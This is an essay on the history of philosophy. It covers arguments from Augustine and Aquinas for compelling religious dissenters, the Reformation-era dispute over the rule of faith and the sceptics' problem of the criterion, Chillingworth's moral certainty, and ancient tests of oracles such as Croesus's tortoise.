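# Historical claims of privileged access to moral truth and the rise of liberal toleration

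## Privileged access to moral truth and the case for compelling dissenters

Religious toleration became one of the central subjects of European political thought after the Reformation, the movement that from 1517 split western Christianity into Catholic and Protestant churches. Most people on every side believed that there was one true religion, that eternal salvation depended on it, and that a good ruler should uphold it. Many also believed that God had given their own church or prophet knowledge of that truth that outsiders lacked. The humanist Sebastian Castellio, the Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza, the English philosopher John Locke and the French Protestant exile Pierre Bayle all argued that such knowledge did not entitle anyone to use force. Their opponents' argument was by then more than a thousand years old, and it was considerably stronger than its modern reputation suggests. The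 defences of toleration make little sense to a reader who does not know it.

### Four claims that come apart

A claim of privileged access is a claim to know moral or religious truth in a way that others cannot use or test. A prophet who hears God's voice makes such a claim, and so does a church that holds that the Holy Spirit keeps its teaching free from error. Ordinary expertise can be tested by others. Anyone who doubts an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse, for example, can watch the sky on the predicted night. People who doubt a prophet have no similar test as long as only the prophet hears the voice.

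Four statements tend to travel together in disputes about such claims:

- there is a moral truth;
- a certain person or body knows it;
- others can recognize that this person or body knows it;
- this person or body may command others.

None of these claims implies the next. Even if there is a right answer to whether Christians should baptize infants, it does not follow that anyone has found it. Suppose a village woman has found it because God told her in a dream. Her neighbours have heard of many such dreams and cannot tell hers from the rest, so their disbelief may be reasonable even though she is right. If they can tell, perhaps because everything she foretold has come true, they have good reason to listen to her. But her knowledge does not settle whether she may have them fined for not listening. Similarly, a surgeon whom the whole town trusts still needs the patient's consent or legal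 authority before she amputates a leg.

Defenders of compulsion often claimed that the truth of a doctrine gave them the right to enforce it. But people could oppose enforcement without doubting the doctrine. Goldie (2010) argues in *Locke on Religious Toleration* that Locke did not doubt his own version of Christian truth, but denied that it justified force.

### What toleration is

To tolerate a belief or practice is to leave it alone despite judging it wrong. Rainer Forst's *Toleration* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides the concept into three components. *Objection* is the judgment that the belief or practice is wrong or bad. *Acceptance* consists of the reasons for tolerating it anyway, which outweigh the objection without cancelling it. *Rejection* marks the limit of toleration, where the reasons against the belief or practice become too strong for any reasons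 for acceptance to outweigh.

A Catholic magistrate (the early modern word for whoever holds civil power) in a town with a Protestant minority might be indifferent to the Protestants' worship, approve of it, or tolerate it. He is indifferent if he does not care how they worship, and he approves if he thinks their sermons do the town good and would like more of them. He tolerates their worship if he believes it offends God but allows it for the sake of peace, and would still step in if they began smashing altars. *Toleration* (Cohen, 2013) illustrates the difference between toleration and approval with the example that people who love Brahms do not tolerate his music.

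Cohen also requires toleration to rest on a principled reason. On this view, a ruler who leaves a sect alone out of laziness or fear does not tolerate it, though philosophers disagree about which reasons count as principled. Forst, by contrast, allows purely pragmatic toleration, where a government permits a minority because repression would have more drawbacks. But he requires the restraint to be voluntary. People who are powerless to stop something only endure it, although a weak minority can be tolerant if it would not suppress others once it had the power.

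Toleration defined this way does not require doubt. The objection component requires the tolerant person to have made up her mind, and she may be certain and even right. A church can therefore claim privileged access to moral truth and still tolerate its critics, if it finds strong enough reasons for acceptance.

### From Luther to the Toleration Act

The controversy ran alongside a long series of wars and settlements:

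- 1517: Martin Luther, a German friar, attacks the sale of indulgences. Four years later he refuses to recant before the emperor, on the ground that scripture binds his conscience.
- 1553: Geneva burns Michael Servetus for heresy with John Calvin's support, and Castellio attacks the execution the following year.
- 1555: The Peace of Augsburg gives Lutherans a legal place beside Catholics in the Holy Roman Empire.
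- 1562–1598: Catholics and Huguenots (French Calvinists) fight a series of civil wars. The St Bartholomew's Day massacre of Huguenots falls in August 1572.
- 1598: Henry IV of France issues the Edict of Nantes, which grants the Huguenots limited toleration.
- 1618–1648: The Thirty Years' War devastates the Empire. The Peace of Westphalia ends it and adds Calvinists to the recognized confessions.
- 1640s: Radical sects multiply during the English civil wars, and Presbyterians, who had themselves suffered under the bishops, demand their suppression.
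- 1670: Spinoza publishes the *Theological-Political Treatise*.
- 1685: Louis XIV revokes the Edict of Nantes. Locke, in Holland, writes his *Letter Concerning Toleration*.
- 1686: Bayle publishes the first two parts of his *Philosophical Commentary*.
- 1689: The English Parliament passes the Toleration Act for Protestant dissenters, and Locke's *Letter* appears in print.

The settlements in this list gave less than their names suggest. In article 15 of *The Religious Peace of Augsburg, 1555*, the emperor and the princes agreed to do no violence to any estate of the Empire (a territory or city with a voice in its assembly) on account of the Lutheran confession. Article 17, extracted in RETOPEA's *Augsburg 1555*, excluded everyone who was neither Catholic nor Lutheran. Ordinary subjects could not choose how to worship. If their faith differed from their ruler's, another article, also in RETOPEA's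 extracts, allowed them to sell their goods and leave with their families, though in some cities the two confessions continued side by side. German History in Documents and Images describes the settlement as negotiated and provisional, and according to the encyclopedia article *Augsburg, Religious Peace of (1555)*, the Empire recovered its internal peace only after 1648.

Henry IV's motive for the Edict of Nantes was openly practical. Forst quotes the king's wish "not to leave any occasion of trouble and difference among our Subjects" in *Between Domination and Justice*, published in Global-e. The Huguenots received freedom of conscience, public worship in certain areas, access to some public offices, and fortresses as a guarantee against attack, according to John Kilcullen and Chandran Kukathas's introduction to Bayle's *A Philosophical Commentary on These Words of the Gospel, Luke 14.23*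 (2005). The king set the terms and his successors could withdraw them, as his grandson did in 1685.

Forst uses the two settlements to illustrate different forms of toleration. At Nantes, an authority permitted a minority to live by its beliefs as long as it accepted its inferior position. At Augsburg, parties of roughly equal strength preferred coexistence to more fighting, and such a bargain may last only as long as the balance of power. The English act of 1689 resembled Nantes in leaving the minority in an inferior position. Goldie points out that dissenters could now worship lawfully but still paid tithes to the established church, and that the law barred them from public office until 1828 unless they took communion in that church.

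### Augustine and the Donatists

The classic defence of religious compulsion comes from the letters of Augustine, a North African bishop whom both Catholics and Protestants later revered. In *Letter 93*, written in 408, he explained why he had come to support the Roman emperors' laws against the Donatists, a rival church that had broken away early in the fourth century. The Donatists rejected Caecilian as bishop of Carthage, alleging that the men who ordained him had surrendered the scriptures to pagan persecutors. The two sides hardly differed on doctrine, but each held that it was the true Church. The laws punished Donatists with fines, exile and confiscation, while the Circumcellions, violent bands on the Donatist side, attacked Catholics and their property.

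Augustine had once opposed coercion. A study on the website Fish Eaters traces that view to a letter of 392, in which he promised the Donatists that his side would not appeal to fear of the civil power. In *Letter 93*, written to Vincentius, the leader of a small Donatist splinter group, he explained that he had worried force would produce "avowed heretics feigning themselves to be Catholics". His fellow bishops had answered him with examples. The first to strike him was his home town, which had once been wholly Donatist but had changed sides out of fear of the imperial edicts and now detested its former party.

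Augustine's central comparison is between coercion and medical treatment. If a man delirious with fever is running towards his death, he argues, a bystander who lets him run wrongs him. One who seizes him and ties him down seems like an enemy but is acting as a friend, and the patient will say so when he recovers. Augustine also compares some Donatists to a lethargic patient, because they admitted that the Catholics were right but found it hard to give up what their fathers had handed down. He thought a law that made them lose some worldly goods would wake them.

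Augustine argues that fear can make a person examine a question he had been content to ignore, and that having examined it, he "now willingly holds what he formerly rejected". He does not think a fine can directly produce belief, and he grants that nobody can be good against his own will. He wants fear combined with instruction, because fear alone would be a sort of tyranny and instruction alone would make little headway against custom. He then reports the thanks of several groups of converts. Some had long wanted to change sides but kept putting it off. Others had never looked into the matter, had believed false rumours about what Catholics did at the altar, or had thought it made no difference which communion a Christian belonged to.

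The converts' gratitude is better evidence than most persecutors offered, but it does not prove that their conversions were sincere. They lived under laws that penalized the church they had left, so a man who was only pretending had good reason to express the same gratitude. Augustine weakens the case further in a longer defence, *Letter 185* (about 417), also titled *A Treatise Concerning the Correction of the Donatists*. He admits there that argument was already persuading people to leave the Donatists before the emperors enforced the laws, and that some of those whom fear brought over only pretended to change.

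Augustine replied to the second point that would-be Catholics had lived in terror of their Donatist neighbours, who destroyed the houses of anyone who spoke up for the other side. Even a pretended convert, he argued, no longer terrorized the real ones. A town that conforms outwardly for long enough will also raise children who have known nothing else. Cohen accepts that force can put people in situations where they gradually come to believe freely, and adds that killing or isolating heretics keeps others from hearing them. So the claim that force never changes belief is too simple an answer to Augustine, who had considered it and given it up.

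Augustine's letter of about 417 to Boniface, a Roman officer in Africa, deals at length with the authority of rulers. Donatists pointed out that the apostles had never asked a king for help. Augustine replied that no king in those days believed in Christ. Now that some did, he argued, they owed God a service that private people could not give. A ruler serves God as a man by living faithfully, but as a king he must also make laws that command what is right and punish what is wrong. Augustine added that states already punished adultery, though God gave human beings free will, and he asked why they should punish a wife's unfaithfulness to her husband but ignore a soul's unfaithfulness to God.

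Augustine found the same sequence of gentleness and then force in the parable of the great supper in Luke 14. When the invited guests stay away, the host first tells his servant to bring in others. There is still room, so he sends the servant out to the highways and hedges with the order "compel them to come in". Augustine took the supper to be the unity of the Church and the hedges to be heresies and schisms. The guests brought in first were those who joined in the age of the apostles, when preachers had only words, and the later ones were those whom Christian rulers would bring in by law. He found a second precedent in Paul, whom Christ struck to the ground and blinded before teaching him anything. Augustine conceded that people guided by love are better than those corrected by fear, but he said the second group is larger.

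These arguments justified coercion only by the side that held the truth. Augustine held that subjects should obey an emperor's laws when they supported truth and disobey them when they supported falsehood, even if the penalties were the same. He considered persecution righteous when the Church inflicted it on the impious out of love, and unrighteous when the impious inflicted it on the Church. In the earlier letter he had asked what counts, when both sides strike, except "who were on the side of truth, and who on the side of iniquity".

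Augustine based his case on scripture rather than private revelation. He cited biblical promises that God's people would spread through all nations and observed that his church had done so, while the Donatists lived mainly in Africa. Vincentius, who had read the same Bible, held that "Catholic" means keeping all of God's commandments and sacraments, whatever the size of the group. Augustine thought that reading absurd, but neither man could appeal to a standard that the other would accept as decisive.

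### Aquinas and the counterfeiters

Eight centuries later, the Dominican friar Thomas Aquinas quoted both of Augustine's letters and sorted their conclusions into rules. In *The Summa Theologica* (English edition of 1947), Aquinas begins from the principle that belief depends on the will. Jews and pagans who have never accepted the Christian faith should therefore not be forced to believe, although Christians may stop them from hindering the faith by blasphemy or persecution. Aquinas argues that heretics and apostates may be physically compelled to keep the faith because they once professed it, just as a person who voluntarily takes a vow is obliged to keep it. He does not address in this article the difficulty that most medieval Christians had made their promise as infants, through godparents at baptism.

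The next part of the work, New Advent's *Question 11. Heresy*, makes the case for the death penalty. Aquinas argues that corrupting the faith, which gives life to the soul, is much graver than counterfeiting money, which supports bodily life. Since secular rulers execute counterfeiters as soon as they convict them, convicted heretics deserve death with even more reason. But he thinks the Church should first show mercy by admonishing the heretic twice. If he remains stubborn, the Church gives up hope of converting him and, to protect others, excommunicates him and hands him to the secular court for execution. A heretic who returns to the Church for the first time keeps his life. One who relapses and repents again may receive penance but is still executed, because sparing him would encourage others to think that heresy carries no penalty.

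Force has a different purpose here than it had for Augustine. A fine might move a Donatist to reconsider, but an execution can only protect other people. Aquinas also saw reasons for restraint. He argued that God permits some evils to preserve greater goods or avoid worse evils, and that human rulers may do the same. He accepted Jewish worship because he thought it bore witness to the Christian faith, and he noted that the Church had at times put up with the rites of heretics and pagans when they were very numerous. This is toleration by Forst's definition, and Aquinas arrived at it without doubting his own faith.

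The comparison with counterfeiting is weak in one respect, because a court judges a heretic by the teaching of the church he has rejected, while a forger accepts the tests of weight and metal that a court applies to his coin. Aquinas did not count every theological mistake as heresy. He says that Augustine and Jerome differed without fault, and that a person who errs without obstinacy and looks carefully for the truth is no heretic. Obstinate denial becomes heresy once the universal Church has defined the doctrine, and the authority to define it rests chiefly with the pope. For someone who accepts the Church's authority, the test is as reliable as testing a coin, but a dissenter who rejects that authority has no reason to trust the result.

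### The five premises

Put together, the two theologians' reasoning comes to five premises:

1. There is a truth on which salvation or right living depends.
2. We know it, and the dissenter is in error.
3. Error does graver harm than punishment.
4. Force can correct error or stop its spread.
5. Whoever knows the truth and holds power may use force for it.

If all five premises hold, those who know the truth and have the power may force those who do not. This conclusion is not barbarous by the standards people apply elsewhere. Governments today restrain delirious patients and quarantine carriers of dangerous diseases, often against their wishes, and few citizens think this cruel. Anyone who accepts the premises cannot consistently object that force is harsh, because, as Augustine argued, leaving a man to destroy himself is harsher.

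The third premise is the most powerful where salvation is at stake. When some Donatists threatened to burn themselves to death if the state pressed them, Augustine asked whether love should abandon everyone to the eternal fires of hell for fear of a brief fire that would consume a few. If the loss of a soul is endless, any finite punishment is worth inflicting for even a small chance of preventing it. But a ruler who forces people out of the true church and into a false one also inflicts an endless loss. The argument therefore depends on the second premise, because it favours force only if the ruler is more likely to drive his subjects towards the truth than away from it.

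The list also omits one of the four claims that tend to appear together. It includes the claims that there is a truth, that we know it, and that we may command, but not the claim that the dissenter can recognize that we know it. Both theologians tried to supply this claim with the idea of obstinacy, which made the heretic someone who resists a truth he has seen or could easily see. Augustine admitted how hard this is to establish. He thought some Donatists knowingly fought against the truth, but that nobody could easily convict them of it, because that sin "lies concealed in the mind".

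The argument outlived the religious unity of western Europe. Goldie shows that Protestants and Catholics alike upheld a fully developed ideology of intolerance in countless sermons and treatises, with "compel them to come in" as its chief text. They accused dissenters of sedition, of breaking the unity of the Church, and of holding errors that endangered their own souls and their neighbours'. The five premises cover only the last of these charges. A ruler who suppresses a sect because he expects it to rebel needs no view about salvation, so an answer to the five premises does not answer his case. In the 1680s, while Louis XIV was pressing the Huguenots to convert, the Archbishop of Paris had passages from Augustine reissued to show that the French Church was treating them as the African Church had treated the Donatists. Bayle wrote the third part of his *Commentary* against that book. Against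 premise 5, he argued that every church that believes itself true would claim the same right. Castellio attacks premise 2, denying that anyone knows the disputed doctrines well enough to kill for them. Spinoza attacks premises 1 and 4, since he ties salvation to justice and charity instead of correct doctrine and thinks that no ruler can command thought. Locke attacks premises 4 and 5, arguing that force does not produce conviction and that governments exist for worldly purposes.

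## The rule of faith and the problem of finding a judge

Medieval courts tried heretics by comparing their opinions with the teaching of the Church. Few people in western Europe disputed that standard, but Luther did. In June 1520 Pope Leo X gave him sixty days to recant or face excommunication, and on the sixtieth day Luther burned the papal bull. At the Diet of Worms in April 1521 he told the emperor that only scripture or clear reason could change his mind, because he did not trust the word of popes or councils alone. *Inventing Epistemology*, a study of how early modern Europeans came to think about belief, points out that he rejected his judges' criteria as well as their arguments.

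Before Worms, theologians who disagreed about indulgences could, in principle, wait for the Church to rule. After Worms, an argument about indulgences soon became an argument about who could settle it. Writers on both sides came to use the term *rule of faith* for the standard for telling true doctrine from false, and *judge of controversies* for a person or body whose ruling would settle a doctrine for everyone. Luther held that each person must answer for his own faith, since nobody can go to heaven or hell on another's behalf. The Jesuit cardinal Robert Bellarmine, who catalogued the differences between Catholics and Protestants in the 1580s, complained that the new heretics let "private persons" judge matters of faith.

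### Erasmus and Luther on certainty

Erasmus of Rotterdam, the most famous scholar of the age, shared many of Luther's complaints about the Church. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desiderius Erasmus*, he worked behind the scenes until about 1522 to keep Luther from being silenced and put to death. He broke with Luther publicly in 1524 in a short book, *On Free Will*. Luther taught that human beings can do nothing towards their own salvation, which depends wholly on God's grace. Erasmus thought that the will contributes something, but also that the question was obscure, that scripture seemed to support both sides, and that Luther had no grounds for being so sure. Where human understanding failed, he preferred to rely on the authority of the Church. He also argued that if several people interpret a passage differently and each swears that the Holy Spirit guides him,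 a bystander still has to decide which to believe.

Luther's reply, *The Bondage of the Will* (1525), reprinted in *Word and Faith*, addresses Erasmus's attitude before turning to free will. Erasmus had written that he would gladly side with the sceptics wherever scripture and the decrees of the Church allowed it, and that he submitted to those decrees whether or not he grasped them. Luther found this intolerable. In the book's best-known line, in the version quoted in Pristine Grace's *Erasmus Scepticism*, he wrote that the Holy Spirit "is not a Skeptic". He also wrote, "Take away assertions and you take away Christianity". By assertion he meant holding to a belief, confessing it and persevering in it, if necessary to the point of death. He demanded this only for what God had revealed in scripture, and agreed that quarrelling over doubtful or useless questions was foolish and impious.

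Certainty of this kind requires a clear source, so Luther had to deny that scripture is obscure. He granted that much about God is hidden, such as the date of the last day, but he distinguished God from scripture. He argued that some verses are hard because readers do not know the vocabulary or grammar, and that the same matter appears in plain words elsewhere. He compared scripture to a fountain in the market square, which is still public even if people in a side street cannot see it. He then distinguished the *external* clarity of the preached text, in which nothing remains obscure, from the *internal* clarity of the reader's heart, which nobody has without the Spirit of God.

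This distinction protects Luther's claim from almost any evidence against it. When a learned reader disagrees with him about a passage, Luther can blame laziness or a darkened heart. He could hardly accuse Erasmus of not knowing the grammar, since Erasmus had published the first printed Greek New Testament to go on sale. Luther's examples also cause problems for his claim. He thought everyone could see the Trinity in scripture, but *Word and Faith* notes that he read this doctrine through the formulas of the early church's creeds. In 1529 he met the Swiss reformer Huldrych Zwingli at Marburg to discuss the words "This is my body". Both men accepted scripture as their rule, but they parted without agreeing on what the words meant.

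Erasmus advises people who cannot judge doctrine for themselves to defer to the Church, but to follow this advice they must first judge that the Church is the right body to defer to. The same advice would have kept a Greek Christian in the Greek church, which rejected the pope's authority. It may be good advice for keeping the peace, but it gives no reason to think the doctrine they accept is true.

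### The sceptics' trilemma

Greek philosophers had described this predicament long before. Sextus Empiricus, a second-century physician whose books are the main surviving source for the Pyrrhonist school of sceptics, asked how anyone can justify a standard of truth when people disagree about the standard itself. This is the *problem of the criterion*. Someone asked to justify a standard has three possible replies. He can support it with a further standard, which needs justifying in turn, and so on without end (a *regress*). He can support it with something that already depends on it (a *circle*). Or he can give no reason (a *bare assumption*), in which case his opponent is equally entitled to assume the opposite.

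Suppose a Lutheran proposes scripture alone as the rule of faith. If asked why he trusts the Bible, he may cite the verse in 2 Timothy that calls all scripture inspired by God, but that verse will persuade only someone who already trusts the Bible. He may appeal instead to the early Christians who collected and handed down its books. He then needs a reason to trust those Christians, and another to trust his sources about them. If he says the Bible is simply where he begins, a Muslim can say the same of the Quran. Even an opponent who grants that the Bible is the word of God can still ask how the Lutheran knows he has understood it.

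A Catholic who proposes the teaching of the Church meets the same three obstacles. He might cite Christ's promise in Matthew's Gospel to build his church on Peter. But if the Church alone can interpret scripture with authority, its reading of this verse relies on the authority he is trying to prove. He can avoid this circularity by pointing to visible marks, such as the Church's age, its spread across the world and the unbroken succession of its bishops. Somebody then has to check the history and decide whether such marks indicate truth. The Greeks also claimed bishops in succession from the apostles. If he offers no reason at all, he has only assumed what Protestants deny. Catholics also disagreed about whether the final word lay with the pope or with a general council, which their Church settled only in 1870.

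A person who is certain feels no need for a further reason, but he still has to know that his certainty comes from the Holy Spirit and not from his upbringing. If he knows this because he feels so certain, he is arguing in a circle. If he tests the feeling against scripture, then scripture is his rule, and the questions about scripture return. If he says that he just knows, a neighbour who is equally certain of the opposite can say the same. Protestant theologians who taught that the Spirit's inner witness assures believers of scripture's authority faced this difficulty too, because they relied on conviction to end the regress of reasons.

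### A law without a judge

Controversialists usually asked these questions about the other side's rule but not their own. The first Latin translation of Sextus appeared in print in 1562, and a larger edition followed in 1569 with a preface by Gentian Hervet, a Catholic opponent of the Reformation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Renaissance Skepticism* recounts that Hervet accused the Reformers of measuring divine things by their natural faculties and hoped the ancient arguments would bring them back to Catholicism. The Pyrrhonists had advised people to follow custom when they could not find the truth. That advice helps the Catholic Church only where Catholicism is the custom, and by 1569 a young man in Saxony or Geneva had grown up with Protestantism. Henri Estienne, who published both editions, was a Calvinist and thought the same arguments would humble proud philosophers and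 leave scripture untouched.

In the early seventeenth century, the French priest François Véron turned the attack into a debating method. He challenged Calvinist ministers to show him their articles of faith in the Bible's own words. When a minister inferred an article from a verse, Véron answered that the inference depended on rules of logic that the Bible does not contain, and on a reasoner who could make mistakes. Pierre Nicole, a French Catholic theologian writing in the 1670s and 1680s, argued that ordinary believers could not settle their religion by examining scripture. A peasant who tried would have to find out which books belong in it, whether his translation was accurate, and whether other passages changed the meaning of the one he was studying, and most peasants could not read. Nicole concluded that God must have provided an easier way, through the authority of a visible church.

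His argument challenged Protestants' pride in not taking their faith on trust. They had long mocked what they called the faith of the collier, a charcoal burner who says he believes what the Church believes and, when asked what that is, answers that the Church believes what he believes. Yet most Protestants also took a great deal on trust. *Inventing Epistemology* notes that Catholic writers accused them of an implicit faith of their own, because they affirmed the authority of scripture without knowing what every verse contained.

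The English Jesuit Matthias Wilson, who wrote as Edward Knott, argued for a living judge in the 1630s. William Chillingworth printed Knott's argument at length in *The Religion of Protestants a Safe Way to Salvation* (1637) in order to answer it. Knott accepted that scripture is as perfect a rule as any writing can be, but he denied that a rule can act as a judge. A kingdom has laws, but it also has judges who hear both parties and tell them who has won. A book is "deaf, dumb, and inanimate", and its words are the same however many times someone reads it. If each party to a lawsuit could interpret the law for himself, no suit would ever end. Some Protestants had answered that the judge was the Holy Spirit speaking in scripture. Knott replied that this would make the Spirit no easier to understand than scripture itself, just as a man who speaks only Latin is no easier to understand than Latin.

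Chillingworth knew the appeal of this argument because he had once accepted it. He was an Oxford scholar and a godson of William Laud, the future Archbishop of Canterbury. According to Neish, the Jesuit John Fisher persuaded him that the Catholic Church could not err in religion. He converted around 1630, went to the English college at Douai, and by 1634 had returned to Protestantism.

Chillingworth's central reply is that Christians must first find the judge, and they disagree about which church is the true one at least as sharply as about any doctrine. He argues that if scripture cannot settle disputes, there is no clear way to settle this one, and if it can settle this one, there is no clear reason it cannot settle others. If God had meant to appoint a judge, he would have named him, because otherwise "our Judge of Controversies should be our greatest Controversie". Protestants and Catholics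 both make a choice, since a Protestant chooses his religion and then looks for a church that teaches it, while a Catholic chooses his church and then accepts its religion.

Knott demanded an infallible guide because fallible readers could not be sure of their conclusions. But a believer can recognize such a guide only with some faculty of his own. If that faculty is infallible, he does not need the guide, and if it is fallible, he may have picked the wrong guide, so anything he learns from it could be wrong. Protestants also objected on the basis of the Catholic doctrine that a sacrament is valid only if the priest intends to perform it. Nobody can see a priest's intention, they argued, so nobody can be certain that a particular pope was validly ordained a priest.

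A Catholic can answer that one fallible choice is still better than a hundred. A patient who knows no medicine may be able to choose a good doctor, and he does better to trust her than to treat himself. This is the best argument for Nicole's position, and it shows that relying on authority can be reasonable, though not that the result is infallible. The patient can ask how the doctor's other patients have fared, but nobody can check how well a church has succeeded in saving souls.

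Chillingworth also asked why the infallible interpreter did not write its interpretations down. If Rome could explain every obscure point in words that needed no further explanation, it could publish those explanations and give the world a written rule that needed no judge. Otherwise, it was not the interpreter Knott described.

Chillingworth also thought the comparison with law courts failed. The loser of a lawsuit has to obey the sentence but need not think it just, he notes in a passage that reappears in *Mr. Chillingworth's Judgement of the Religion of Protestants*, a selection published in 1680. A judge of doctrine would require people to believe that the ruling was correct, which only an infallible judge could fairly do. He adds that two neighbours can hold different opinions without wronging each other, whereas two men cannot both own the same piece of land. Aquinas, who compared heretics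 to counterfeiters, would have disputed the claim that differences of opinion wrong no one.

### Chillingworth's reasonable assurance

If every route to faith depends on fallible human judgement, either faith is impossible or it does not need infallible grounds. Chillingworth held that it does not need them. *William Chillingworth and the Origins of Anglo-American Philosophy of Religion* (Sweet, 2024) explains that Chillingworth distinguished the certainty of a mathematical proof from *moral certainty*, which rests on evidence such as testimony and probable inference and is the most that many subjects allow. A judge can err and still be certain enough of the evidence to sentence a murderer to death. Travellers sometimes lose their way, but a Londoner walking from the Temple to Whitehall can still be sure that he will pass Charing Cross.

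He applied this to Christianity. His first premise was that whatever God reveals is true, which he thought evident to anyone who understands it. His second was that God revealed the articles of the Christian faith. For this he claimed only moral certainty, based on such evidence as the goodness of Christian teaching. The conclusion that the articles are true can be no more certain than the weaker premise, so God asks people to believe it only as firmly as the premises deserve. To demand more, he wrote elsewhere in the book, is like ordering a man to ride ten miles an hour on a horse that can manage only five.

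Luther would have thought this too little to die for, but Chillingworth says in the 1680 selection that he would gladly lose his life for the Bible if he had to. He adds that he would be sorry if Christians were the ones to take it.

Chillingworth's answer does not defeat the trilemma. He admits that a book cannot prove its own truth and rests the Bible's authority on universal tradition, the common testimony of Christians everywhere, which he calls "credible of it self". A Pyrrhonist would call this a bare assumption. Chillingworth denies only that starting from one is a disgrace, since nobody has anything better. By the same standard, a Catholic who has weighed the evidence for his church with equal care may be just as reasonable. Chillingworth could largely accept this. Sweet reads him as arguing more that Protestantism is allowable than that Catholicism is false.

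A more serious weakness lies in Chillingworth's claim that scripture is plain in everything necessary to salvation. He also holds that when honest, intelligent and impartial people still differ about a point after mature consideration, their disagreement is the surest sign that the point is not evident, so any doctrine on which such people differ must be unnecessary to salvation. The Socinians, a movement that began in sixteenth-century Italy, read the Bible closely and found no Trinity in it. Either the Trinity, which Luther had listed among the plainest truths, is not necessary to salvation, or every Socinian is careless or dishonest. Few churches were willing to say the first, and the second is Luther's own explanation of why people disagreed with him. Chillingworth's enemies, unsurprisingly, called him a Socinian.

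### Popkin's thesis and its critics

The historian Richard Popkin argued in *The History of Scepticism* (1960, later expanded twice) that the Reformation raised the problem of the criterion in religion, and that the rediscovery of Sextus then spread doubt to every kind of knowledge. He treated the French essayist Michel de Montaigne as the turning point. Montaigne warned in the 1570s that people who learn to doubt some articles of their religion soon doubt the rest, and he also turned the sceptics' arguments against the senses and reason. In Popkin's view, much of early modern philosophy was an attempt to recover from the resulting crisis.

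The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects the main objections to Popkin's account. Charles Schmitt showed in 1972 that sixteenth-century readers also learned scepticism from Cicero, whose milder version lets people act on what seems probable, though he conceded that Sextus mattered more. José Raimundo Maia Neto has since argued that this milder tradition was itself a substantial influence. Luciano Floridi found that manuscripts of Sextus circulated more widely in the Middle Ages than Popkin supposed. Other historians have studied fourteenth-century philosophers such as John Buridan, who asked whether God might be deceiving us and decided that knowledge does not require ruling out every conceivable doubt. Chillingworth's moral certainty therefore had a medieval precedent. Sebastian Castellio had also defended reasonable belief without certainty in the 1550s and 1560s.

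Chronology also limits what Popkin can claim. Erasmus and Luther quarrelled almost forty years before Sextus was in print, and according to the encyclopedia, the ancient problem figured only indirectly in their dispute. People could see without reading Sextus that they had no agreed way of settling their differences, though he gave them a sharper statement of the difficulty. The critics' objections are compatible with a more modest thesis, that religious controversy made an old philosophical problem urgent for people who were not philosophers. *Inventing Epistemology* also traces to these disputes the idea that each person has a duty to have reasons for what he believes. Protestants had preached this against the collier's faith for more than a century before Locke, an admirer of Chillingworth, worked it into a philosophical theory.

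### What the deadlock proves

The deadlock between the two churches does not show that both should have suspended judgement, as a Pyrrhonist would have advised. Suppose two brothers claim the same field, each has a will that the other calls a forgery, and the witnesses are dead. Neither can prove his claim to the other, but it does not follow that their father left the field to nobody. One brother may even have watched him sign, and so know that the field is his without being able to show it. Similarly, God may protect the Catholic Church from error, or scripture alone may be the rule of faith, even though neither side could prove its claim to the other.

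The two sides lacked a *recognized method* for settling their religious disputes, meaning a procedure that both accepted. They did have such methods for some other questions. In 1440 the Italian scholar Lorenzo Valla argued that the Donation of Constantine, a document that supposedly gave the popes power over the western empire, contained Latin that nobody wrote in Constantine's time. Protestants eagerly repeated the argument, but by about 1600 the Catholic historian Cesare Baronius had also accepted that the document was not genuine. Both sides could date a document by its Latin, but neither knew of a test that the other would accept for whether the will is free or which church is the true one.

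A magistrate who accepted the case for compulsion could therefore still claim that he knew the truth, and he might have been right. He had more trouble justifying the charge of obstinacy, on which Aquinas's definition of heresy depended. A Lutheran who had searched the scriptures and concluded that the pope had no authority to define doctrine was not defying a judge he recognized. To convict him of obstinacy, the court had to assume that the pope had this authority, which was the point in dispute.

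## Oracles and private revelations that vouch for themselves

Catholics and Protestants who argued about the rule of faith could read the same Bible and check each other's quotations. A prophet who reports a voice that only he heard gives his listeners much less to examine. If they ask how he knows the voice was God's, he may answer that the voice told him so. A source is *self-authenticating* when the only proof of its reliability comes from the source itself, as when a job applicant writes his own reference. The reference may be accurate, but an employer who does not know the applicant learns little from it.

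People in the ancient world understood this problem and tried to make the claims of oracles and prophets *checkable*, meaning that someone who does not already trust the source can test them. As far as Arieti can tell in *Testing the Oracles*, the first such test in European history took place in the sixth century BC.

### Croesus and the tortoise

Persia's growing power worried Croesus, king of Lydia in what is now western Turkey. Before he asked the oracles whether to attack, he wanted to find out which of them he should trust. In the Greek historian Herodotus's account, which *Croesus, Prophecy, Misfortune* gives in an adapted translation, he sent messengers to seven oracles. On the hundredth day after leaving his capital, they were to ask what Croesus was doing at that moment and write down the answer. That day, he cut up a tortoise and a lamb himself and boiled them together in a bronze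 cauldron with a bronze lid. At Delphi, some 300 miles away, Apollo's priestess told the messengers, before they had asked, that she could smell a tortoise boiling with lamb's flesh, with bronze below and bronze above.

The test was well designed. Croesus thought of the dish only after the messengers had left, so they could not have leaked it, and he chose something nobody would guess. He then sent Delphi a fortune in gold and asked whether he should go to war with Persia. The priestess answered that if he did, he would destroy a mighty empire. He attacked and lost, which destroyed his own empire and made him the prisoner of the Persian king Cyrus.

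The second question was much harder to check. Croesus had known the answer to the first before he asked it, and a wrong reply would have done him no harm. He could learn the answer to the second only by sending his army to fight, and the priestess's words fitted victory and defeat equally well. Only a stalemate could have proved her wrong. The tortoise was evidence that Delphi could report a hidden fact about the present, but not that it could foresee the result of a war, still less that its priests would tell a generous customer plainly that he was going to lose one. Oenomaus, a Cynic philosopher of the second century AD, made this objection to Apollo directly. He complained that the god was proud of knowing about the tortoise, but on the war "there you were at a stand". The French writer Bernard de Fontenelle quotes the passage in *The History of Oracles and the Cheats of the Pagan Priests*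 (English translation, 1688).

Herodotus, in the *Histories* (1920 translation), reports that when Croesus protested, the priestess at Delphi told him he should have sent again to ask which empire the god meant, and that Croesus accepted the blame. Arieti is kinder to Croesus. In *Inquiries to Delphi and to Amphiaraus* he points out that the oracle had also advised Croesus to find strong Greek allies, which would be odd advice to a man about to destroy himself. He also notes that Cicero thought the whole story of the oracles was invented. In *Xenophon in Seven Volumes*, Xenophon's Croesus concludes instead that he offended Apollo by testing him at all, since even a gentleman dislikes people who mistrust him. Trusting without testing is reasonable between friends, who have a shared past to judge by, but a stranger who does so at an oracle has only the oracle's word.

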